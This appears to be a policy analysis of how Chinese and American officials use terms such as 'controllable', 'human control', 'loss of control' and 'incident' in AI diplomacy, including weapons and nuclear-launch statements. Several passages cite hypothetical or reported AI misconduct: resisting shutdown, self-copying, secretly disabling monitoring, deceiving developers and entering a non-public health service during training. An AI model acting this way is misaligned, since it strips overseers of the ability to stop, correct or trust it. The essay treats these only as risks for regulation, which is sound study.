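Texts that state who should have control and what counts as a failure would help settle which meaning of "safe and controllable" AI Beijing intends, but more speeches won't. The forms that companies have to fill in would also help. A requirement to report where a product was made is mainly about suppliers, while a requirement to report how long operators took to shut a system down, and whether it resisted, is about people controlling machines.

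Regulators' decisions would be even better evidence. If a Chinese regulator rejected a domestic model because it resisted shutdown, that would clearly show that the fear of runaway AI influences regulation in practice. If the regulator also approved a foreign model that its users could reliably stop, that would show that "controllable" doesn't simply mean Chinese. Until then, the phrase has probably expressed worries about both human and national control since about 2019.

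*Anquan kekong* fails the first of the four questions for a shared term, because it refers to the same hazard in both languages only if the text specifies who controls what. It does better on domestic use, at least in Beijing, but an American official could defend "under human control" at home far more easily than "secure and controllable".

The phrase has also given domestic suppliers an advantage in China. The US government could use it the same way, by declaring that no Chinese model is controllable because its developer answers to the Communist Party.

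A promise of "safe and controllable" technology is easier to check if it means national control, the meaning that worries American companies, than if it means human control. A bank regulator can count machines and calculate whether a bank has reached 75 percent. Human control has no equally simple measure, though outside observers could watch operators try to stop a system and time how long it takes. Negotiators who care about runaway AI could write that operators must be able to stop and correct the AI systems they run, even if a system acts to prevent it. They could leave chips and source code to the trade talks.

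## Human control over weapons, nuclear launch and AI systems

"Human control" is probably the AI safety phrase that the Chinese and American governments both accept most readily, and it alarms fewer people than "controllable" does. Xi says AI should always remain under human control, the White House used the phrase after Biden met Xi in 2024, and Bessent used similar wording in November 2026. But the phrase can mean that a person is able to stop a system, approves what it does, or has the lawful authority to decide how it is used. A system can be under one of these kinds of control without the others, and officials use much the same words for all three.

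### Control or judgment

Governments have argued longest about human control over weapons. Since November 2012, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2013, Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law, called for "meaningful human control" over each attack. The group left "meaningful" open, partly so that governments would have to explain how much control they considered enough.

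At UN talks in 2018, American officials explained why they resisted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". They argued that "control" suggests somebody steers the weapon, but many ordinary missiles have no one steering them after launch. An officer can still exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. A sailor who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it has control but exercises little judgment. The officials also wanted a flexible word like "appropriate", because a gun that shoots down missiles needs different supervision from a drone that targets people.

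That flexibility makes the promise hard for outsiders to interpret. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the American phrase has lacked a clear definition. If the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, a Chinese general can't tell what the directive rules out.

Both phrases are hard to translate into Chinese. *You yiyi* (有意义), the usual translation of "meaningful", also means "worthwhile". *Panduan* (判断), "judgment", can also apply to machines. The Chinese glossary team writes of the "prediction or judgment" of sensors and autonomous weapons, so a translator has to keep the word "human".

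Both glossary teams defined "meaningful human control" in 2024, although neither country's military officially uses the term. The Chinese team at Tsinghua CISS points out that scholars developed the concept. The team takes the term to mean that people must confirm what a weapon does at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

The American team at Brookings took its definition of human control from a primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists on military technology. Under this definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the attack is lawful. The designers must also have tested the weapon, and the operators need proper training.

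The American definition concerns the quality of a decision, while the Chinese one mostly concerns its timing. A single well-informed decision before launch could meet the American definition. Confirming every strike after a glance at a blurry image could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

The table applies both definitions to four weapons, and adds whether China's 2022 proposal at the UN would prohibit each one.

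| Weapon | American definition | Chinese definition | China's proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that waits for an operator to confirm each target | Meets it if the operator knows enough to judge the strike | Meets it | Not covered |
| Drone sent to destroy any air-defense radar in a set area | Probably meets it if the operator knows what else is there | Fails, since nobody confirms the target before the strike | Not covered |
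| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically while a sailor watches | Probably meets it | Fails if read literally | Not covered |
| Swarm that kills anyone it finds, learns as it goes, and has no recall signal | Fails | Fails | Covered |

Both navies already have guns like the one in the third row, so the Chinese team probably didn't mean its definition to be read that literally.

### What China would prohibit

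China's proposed ban covers only the last weapon in the table because it applies only to weapons with all five "unacceptable" features. A designer could avoid the ban by adding a way to recall the weapon or switching off its ability to learn in the field. The law of war already forbids one of the five, indiscriminate killing. In the 2022 working paper that contains the proposal, China also warns that "general prohibitions or restrictions" may weaken countries' legitimate defenses, since a weapon can act autonomously at some stages of an attack without killing indiscriminately.

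But China also wants to regulate the weapons it calls "acceptable" by requiring that they always remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. That could be demanding, because armies want autonomy partly so that a drone can finish its attack after an enemy jams its radio, when nobody can intervene. China could perhaps still call such a drone acceptable, because its definition includes no test of whether intervention works.

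Some American legislators want rules much like these. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill with provisions meant to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, operators would need to be able to supervise the weapons, stop them and switch to manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. A weapon that followed these rules would probably count as "acceptable" in China. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

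### At the UN and the military AI summits

The two governments have moved closer at international meetings, mostly because the United States has become less willing to endorse the texts they produce. In December 2023 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Two years later the United States voted against a similar resolution.

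The summits on responsible military AI followed the same course. Both governments endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul a year later, the United States supported a more detailed blueprint and China did not. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the organizers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. Neither government signed the declaration at that summit, which was held in Spain.

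*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes an expert commission's recommendations for that process, including human responsibility for military AI from design to use. It compares asking for such conditions today to "screaming into the void" and notes that Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons.

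In autumn 2026, diplomats at the UN talks in Geneva doubted that an expert group would agree on anything because the United States and Russia objected, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group eventually adopted a heavily cut text. Xinhua, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reported that American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions on the last day. One would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably. Another would have required people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike, which is very close to what the Chinese glossary team means by meaningful human control. Xinhua did not report what China's delegation wanted.

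In November, seven countries proposed formal negotiations at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last day, delegates still had a draft that would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames Russia and the United States without mentioning China. China may have supported the stronger text, or it may have had no need to object while others were doing so.

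### From judgment to the chain of command

The Pentagon may not keep its own phrase. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the requirement for human judgment in non-lethal or less risky weapons. By late September the government had not published the update.

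The memorandum also introduced different language. It asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to First Amendment Watch. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs directive on AI use in national security apparatus* (2026) describes the aim as keeping military AI controllable and accountable under constitutional command structures.

Control here means lawful authority. This could rule out both a weapon that ignores orders and a supplier that limits what the weapon may do. The memorandum came only months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. A drone that picks and kills its own targets would be consistent with the chain of command as long as an authorized officer had sent it to do so. A Chinese general would readily accept this idea, since China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, but each army's obedience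 to its own commanders doesn't create any commitment between the two countries.

### The nuclear statement

The agreement on nuclear weapons grew out of a broader idea that failed. Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. They announced only talks between officials on AI. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* suggests that the officials didn't address nuclear decisions either when they met in Geneva in May 2024.

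The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar promises. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The Track 2 experts had agreed on the principle by then, so the idea was at least familiar in Beijing.

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). A report carried by the radio station WUTC (2024) noted that it was new mainly for China.

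The American and Chinese governments each published an account of the meeting between Biden and Xi. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that the leaders "affirmed" the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), carried on the Chinese government's English website, states that they "stressed" the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

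- "Affirmed" implies that both sides already held the principle, while "stressed" only gives it emphasis. Neither verb is a promise, although Sullivan told reporters that the leaders had "agreed".
- "Instead of AI" appears only in the Chinese version. The American sentence has no machine in it, so it would also exclude a simple sensor that fired missiles whenever it detected a nuclear explosion. A lawyer could argue that Xinhua's wording doesn't, because such a sensor isn't AI. It would be a weak argument, since no human controls the sensor either.
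- Both versions have "human control" and "the decision to use nuclear weapons", word for word. Neither names the human, which suits two governments with very different constitutions.

The surrounding sentences differ more. The White House adds that the leaders affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Xinhua mentions cooperation and "AI for good for all", but no risks and no other military uses. These omissions may only reflect the length of the news item, which is two sentences. Still, someone who read only that item would think that, apart from the nuclear issue, the presidents had discussed AI only in positive terms.

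The statement was possible because it required little of either country. It concerns only the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which top leaders in both countries make rarely if ever and already keep for themselves. A leader who let a machine make that decision would give up personal power, which Xi in particular seems unlikely to do. Neither country had to give up warheads, delay a program or admit inspectors. The wording also doesn't rank the two countries, even though the American arsenal is much larger.

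The Lima statement leaves out nearly everything that happens before the decision. AI can still interpret warning data, pick targets and draw up the options. A president with ten minutes to respond and a screen showing that an attack is almost certainly under way controls the decision in the sense of approving it, but he may have little room to exercise judgment. A month before the Lima meeting, the general in charge of American nuclear forces said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. That position is consistent with the statement and leaves room for extensive use of AI.

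Conventional weapons are also missing. An autonomous submarine hunter that sank a missile submarine could start a nuclear crisis even if no one had delegated a nuclear decision. Neither government can check how the other has set up its command system.

### Whether it still stands

Neither government appears to have withdrawn or repeated the statement since Trump returned to office. The American version is still on an archive of Biden's website, labeled "historical material". The statement was never a treaty, so it can't legally lapse or be violated, and a new president can stop mentioning it.

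The substance of American policy has not changed much. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's 2026 draft is blunter and would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted this language from a Democratic bill. The committee did not accept a separate Democratic proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so its draft is about as narrow as the Lima statement.

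The principle therefore probably has enough support in Washington to survive, whatever happens to the joint version. If the Trump administration wanted an easy agreement with Beijing, it could repeat the 2024 sentence, though it might prefer to write its own.

### "Loss of control" and *shikong*

When officials discuss AI systems in general, they tend to describe control as something people might lose. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council about AI becoming a "runaway wild horse". MIRI, an American research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zhang wanted to prevent both "risks beyond human control" and "autonomous machine killing", and his remedy for both was to make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments".

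Later Chinese texts combine several remedies. TC260's Framework 2.0 reserves the final decision for people, which is a form of approval, and also includes "circuit breakers" to stop the system. An operator could have either without the other. A hospital might require a doctor to approve every treatment an AI recommends but have no quick way to switch the system off, while a trading firm might have an off switch but let the system trade without anyone's approval.

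The idea of lawful authority also appears, though less openly. According to Sheehan and Singer, the party fears that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily. An American safety researcher would share the concern about humanity's survival, but not necessarily the concern about who governs China.

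Li Qiang's glossary entry for Tsinghua CISS adds another kind of failure, "behavioral loss of control", taken from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. In this failure, an agent leaves its intended course because its objective is wrong, it mismanages resources or its behavior drifts over time, with unpredictable physical results. American engineers would recognize these problems, but Li's remedies also include filters that keep a model's output "compliant". In China, compliance could cover political content, so a chatbot that says something forbidden might conceivably count as a small case of *shikong*.

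English definitions are not settled either. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that definitions of "loss of control" vary widely in scope and in the time they cover. They propose grading events by severity and duration, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. A delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address would be at most a deviation, while a system that copied itself and defeated every attempt to shut it down would be near strict loss of control. Li's definition covers the whole range, while the American glossary's excludes most minor cases.

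The official American vocabulary for control is narrower than the Chinese one. America's AI Action Plan treats control mainly as a research problem, and the June 2026 memorandum treats it as obedience to the chain of command. Neither document is much help to a diplomat translating *shikong* ("loss of control") in a Chinese draft.

### Bessent's phrase

Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, 2026. He said he expected the new AI dialogue to include exchanges of best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

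The phrase suggests different kinds of control. "Human judgment" is the Pentagon's term and can mean a decision made long before a system acts. "In command" refers to authority. The same sentence also mentions testing, which suggests control in the engineering sense of being able to stop and correct a model. "This technology" refers to what the administration calls super intelligence, so it could cover any AI system, even one as simple as a spam filter.

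An AI system might defend a power grid against cyberattacks by cutting off foreign networks within seconds. Its operators can switch it off, and the company's managers lawfully approved its use, but nobody approves each response because waiting for approval would let the attack succeed. Bessent could say that human judgment was firmly in command. A Chinese official whose hospital had just lost its connection might object that no human had decided to cut it off.

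A Chinese translator would have to choose a more specific term. *Zhihui* (指挥) means command, as in directing troops, and would make the sentence sound military. *Zhudao* (主导) means that people play the leading role, which is mild enough for almost any AI policy. *Zhangkong* (掌控) means to keep something in one's grasp, and is closest to the control that Chinese frameworks describe. Xi's "under human control" would be the simplest equivalent, but it drops "judgment", the term that American policy uses to allow a machine to act alone after a person has activated it.

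The phrase is probably best read as a broad statement of authority. It came from a prepared speech about both competition and cooperation, and Bessent committed the two countries only to exchanging practices. Still, it is useful to have a senior Trump official on record supporting something Xi also says he wants. The phrase doesn't include "safety", "governance" or "controllable", which have all caused trouble in Washington.

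### Does agreement on nuclear launch carry over?

The Track 2 dialogue offers some support for the view that shared wording reflects real agreement. By April 2024, Brookings reported, its experts had agreed not only on nuclear launch but also that AI-enabled weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The phrase combines the Pentagon's "appropriate" with its critics' "control". The similarity between China's "acceptable" weapons and the Senate committee's draft suggests that the experts were not just being polite. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that framing the debate as a complete ban or nothing may hide points on which governments already agree, although it admits that a closer look could reveal more disagreement.

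Officials in both countries also take less bureaucratic risk when they reuse words their leaders have approved than when they propose new ones. The leaders have already approved "human control over the decision to", so negotiators could keep that phrase and change the words after it. Sun Chenghao's proposal to extend the nuclear principle to other strategic systems takes this approach. The approach seems most promising for decisions that resemble a nuclear launch because they are rare, grave and already made by top leaders, such as an attack on the other country's early-warning satellites.

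One argument against requiring human approval for other weapons, as for nuclear launch, is that autonomy is more useful in them. Neither side gains much by letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but an army can gain a lot from drones that react faster than people and keep working when radio links fail. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) concludes that innovation, military advantage and great-power status seem to matter most in the debate. A war may also involve thousands of strikes a day by many operators, so requiring human approval could decide who wins a battle, even though it has no drawback for a nuclear launch. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organizing itself around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, 2026, describes guidance for setting up a command that Defense Secretary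 Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

On ordinary weapons, the record since Lima mostly supports the skeptics. The presidents dropped drones from the 2023 idea and kept the nuclear part. Neither government signed in Spain, and American diplomats helped remove human review of targets from the Geneva text. If the nuclear sentence had created momentum, some sign of it should have appeared within two years. An agreement that people must approve each strike looks out of reach. A requirement that operators be able to stop a weapon while they are in contact with it has better prospects, because both armies would presumably want this anyway.

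Human control of AI systems outside the military is less settled. The incentive is partly like the nuclear one, since a model that escapes its developer's control is no use to that developer's government. But private companies make the decisions here, not a president, and they make them constantly. Requiring a person to approve each one would remove much of the reason for using AI agents. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, only whoever is running it can stop it. The two governments could still agree that every developer must be able to halt its most capable systems during training and internal use, and must test whether the halt works when the system tries to avoid it. This would take a company some time and computing power, but it wouldn't have to slow down every task, and neither government would have to accept the other's idea of who should be in charge.

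## What both governments have accepted and how each described it

Since 2023, China and the United States have accepted several of the same texts about AI, but each government has usually described them differently to its own public. These paired descriptions are probably the best evidence on whether the two governments need the same words to act together. People who write glossaries tend to think they do, at least for the important terms, while diplomats often prefer a text that each side can explain differently at home.

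### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union accepted a joint declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They mentioned cybersecurity, biotechnology and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Few other texts that both governments have accepted come as close to describing an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

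The drafters avoided the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, without defining the word. Their warning covers both attacks and accidents by including harm that is "deliberate or unintentional". It therefore means much the same to Chinese readers, who saw *anquan* in the summit's name, and to American readers, who saw "safety". The British hosts led the drafting, so neither China nor the United States had to accept the other's text.

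The two delegations used the summit for different purposes. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, said that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, promoted the new American AI Safety Institute. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, including the United States but not China, agreed on testing new models before release. The British had planned that session for like-minded countries, so China's absence was not due to a disagreement over wording.

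### Two accounts of Geneva

Two weeks later, near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a "modest deliverable" and noted that the talks' form and substance remained unclear. The White House wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese summary listed a government dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation, without giving the dialogue's purpose.

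Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and each government then published its own summary.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI's risks, global governance and each side's other concerns |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Beneficial, safe and fair (有益、安全、公平) |
| How to reach wider agreement | Build global consensus around those three qualities | Use the UN as the main channel |
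| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI |
| Why keep talking | To manage competition responsibly | To carry out what the two presidents had agreed |

Each government's summary of the meeting includes only one of the two complaints. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government mentioned in its summary.

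Brookings calls the meeting a "mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

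*Fengxian* (风险) and "risk" match well enough that a better translation would not have helped much. But an engineer who has come to discuss how models fail will make little progress with a diplomat who has come to discuss chip controls. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office, although the presidents made their statement on nuclear weapons that November.

### The two UN resolutions

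The two governments agreed more closely at the UN that year. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity building. Each government co-sponsored the other's text, and no country asked for a vote on either. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only non-military AI.

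The American title is awkward to translate because it uses both "safe" and "secure", and *anquan* can mean either. The UN's Chinese version, 安全、可靠和值得信赖 (*anquan*, *kekao* and "worthy of trust"), renders "safe" as *anquan* and "secure" as *kekao*, the ordinary word for "reliable".

This translation makes the American phrase resemble Xi's own formula, "safe, reliable and controllable". A Chinese reader finds two of Xi's three adjectives in the title of an American resolution. But "secure" conveys protection from attack in English, and the Chinese version conveys it only if the reader takes *anquan* to include it. If an American and a Chinese lawyer argued about whether the resolution asks governments to protect models from theft, they would be interpreting different words.

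In the Chinese resolution, member states called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which an American diplomat could take as a plea for open markets. On the day the Assembly adopted the text, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI did not fit such an environment, and called on Washington to reverse them. His remarks exposed a disagreement that the wording had obscured. The resolution survived the disagreement, mostly because the phrase did not require anyone to act.

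### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of its three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Chinese government announced a dialogue but no agenda. Before the Beijing meeting, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a broader discussion than the one Bessent planned, about keeping powerful models from non-state actors.

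Bessent thought the talks might start within four to eight weeks. By July, officials were planning them for September, and the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to settle some basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The two governments have not announced a definition of "frontier AI model", and the term that got the most attention was the name of the technology itself.

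Trump and Xi described China's position differently. On September 24, during Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi, at the White House the same day, urged safeguards and human control.

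Late the next evening, the White House published the results of the visit in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). China published its own list on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the English passages on AI from both, and they are almost identical. Apart from the order of the two countries and the tense of "agree", they differ in three places:

- The White House has "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever China has "AI".
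- The White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue, while China wrote that they agree on "the establishment" of it.
- The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

The two governments' texts use different names for the technology, but both describe the same dialogue, the same subject matter of "risks and benefits" and the same channel for incidents. They are so similar that the negotiators probably agreed on a single English text, and each government then used its own term. This is good evidence that two governments can agree on an action without agreeing on what to call its subject.

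### Did China accept "super intelligence"?

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's government probably never agreed to this in the sense the White House meant, since it used "artificial intelligence" within a day.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered questions about the name that Saturday. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson attaches importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term". The Chinese original, which the Communist Party journal Qiushi reprinted, uses *tifa* (提法) for "choice of the term". A *tifa* is a way of phrasing something, and in Chinese politics the word often refers to an officially approved formula. Respecting "the American side's *tifa*" is polite, but it attributes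 the term to the Americans without adopting it. The spokesperson added that parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus", which suggests that they had not yet agreed on the term.

Chinese writers evidently felt no pressure to change their terminology. An October 1 China Economic Net commentary on the new dialogue uses the usual Chinese word for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), throughout and never mentions super intelligence.

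Trump's reason for the change does not translate into Chinese either. He has said that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese *rengong* means "man-made" and doesn't suggest a fake. It can even mean that a person does the work, as when callers ask for *rengong* service to reach a human instead of an automated menu.

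### What the new name takes away

Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human abilities, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The title of the Chinese edition uses *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), literally "super-level intelligence", and Chinese researchers use that term for the same idea. Having a word for such a system allows people who hope to build it and people who want to prevent it to argue about it.

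In English, a writer can distinguish "superintelligence", the hypothetical system, from the administration's "super intelligence" by spelling the latter as two words. The two terms sound the same in a speech, and Chinese uses *chaoji zhineng* for both. An interpreter at the new dialogue would have to guess which one the speaker meant, or interrupt to ask.

In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. If "superintelligence" is given the administration's meaning, they were asking to stop the whole industry.

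The new name could also cause unnecessary alarm. If an American duty officer reports an "SI incident" at a laboratory and the Chinese side translates it literally, the first reader in Beijing may think a machine is beyond human control, even if a customer service program has only leaked some addresses. Officials who have dealt with each other for a while will learn to ignore the name, but a new officer may be on duty during the first emergency.

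This damage is limited. People can still describe the hypothetical system in a sentence, and both governments know which meetings "SI Dialogue" and "AI Dialogue" refer to. The name mostly makes it harder to discuss the most extreme risks, which have been a small part of the agenda so far.

### What counts as an incident

"Incident" appears in both governments' English texts, and the Chinese summary that Hong Kong China News Agency reported uses *shijian* (事件), which is a good match. Both words can refer to anything from a data leak to a clash between armed forces, and neither implies that anyone is at fault.

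Stan reported that American officials had proposed something narrower before the summit, with alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, but neither government included that limit in its published text. The technology writer Wang Zhiyuan argued in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") that the two sides had not settled who decides what a serious threat is. In Wang's account, Beijing wants equal terms and opposes a threshold that one side sets. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had warned in May that China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

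The governments need some threshold for when to call. Wang cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which recorded 306 cases of AI systems getting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If officials had to call about every one, their counterparts would soon stop paying attention.

Domestic rules in the two countries point to different thresholds. Chinese emergency plans usually sort events into four grades, from "ordinary" to "especially serious", and the grade determines who must respond. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies also have four levels. They put misinformation that threatens national security at the top level and do not list loss of control.

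American usage is less uniform. Federal agencies grade cyber incidents from 0 to 5 by their likely effect on matters such as public health, the economy and national security. California has a more specific definition for AI in Senate Bill 53, under which a "critical safety incident" includes death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a frontier model. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

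If a model secretly disabled its own monitoring during an internal project and the developer caught it before anyone was hurt, California could treat this as a critical safety incident, but a Chinese official would find no suitable grade for it in TC260's guidelines. If AI-generated rumors caused a run on several banks, a Chinese official might give the event the highest grade, but it would probably not be a critical safety incident in California, where the definition concerns frontier models and physical harm or catastrophe. Each government could therefore sincerely think it had nothing to report while the other expected to be told.

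The two governments may also differ on what "prompt" means. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. So an American official might fail to warn Beijing simply because the developer had not yet told the government.

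Bessent described the promise as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving "its" models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese text refers only to "AI incidents", without specifying whose models are involved. If criminals in a third country use a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Washington might think China has a duty to notify it. Beijing could answer that neither the criminals nor the computers were Chinese, and that it learned of the attack from the news.

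### A failure that looks like an attack

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Christopher LaRoche, writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also used the Cold War contacts as an example, but argued that China and the United States still lack two things. According to EconoTimes, these are shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Without them, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian had given the same warning from Beijing in May.

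Suppose an American company's model gets onto the internet during training and enters a Chinese government database. The Chinese operators can see an intrusion from American servers, but not whether anybody ordered it. The company may not have noticed the intrusion, or may think it too minor to report because the model took nothing, so the American government doesn't call. Officials in Beijing who know about the channel may treat that silence as a sign of guilt, whereas without the channel they would not have expected a call.

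In a similar case in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. After decades of alliance with the United States, Australia had more reason to believe an innocent explanation than China would have.

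An AI mistake could also cause a military confrontation. Wang cites a September 18 CNN story about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were airborne and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

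Wang suspects that this near miss led to the incident channel, because Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York two days after CNN published its story. The dates are weak evidence, because officials had been planning September talks since at least July. Neither government has connected the two events.

The ship is a more useful test of the word "incident". No model escaped, no one breached a network, and nothing happened to the ship. An American official could call it an internal error that the military's checks had caught, while a Chinese official would surely call it a serious incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to accelerate work on military crisis communications, so it isn't obvious which channel the Americans should have used if they had wanted to tell Beijing.

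### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterward that the two leaders thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI. He added that they had not gone into a definition. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the impression of a joint decision, but the phrase comes from Trump.

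Unlike the American account, the Chinese one mentions neither guardrails nor super intelligence. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the Chinese government's English website, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes the remark only to Xi, and none of the comments it attributes to Trump concern AI.

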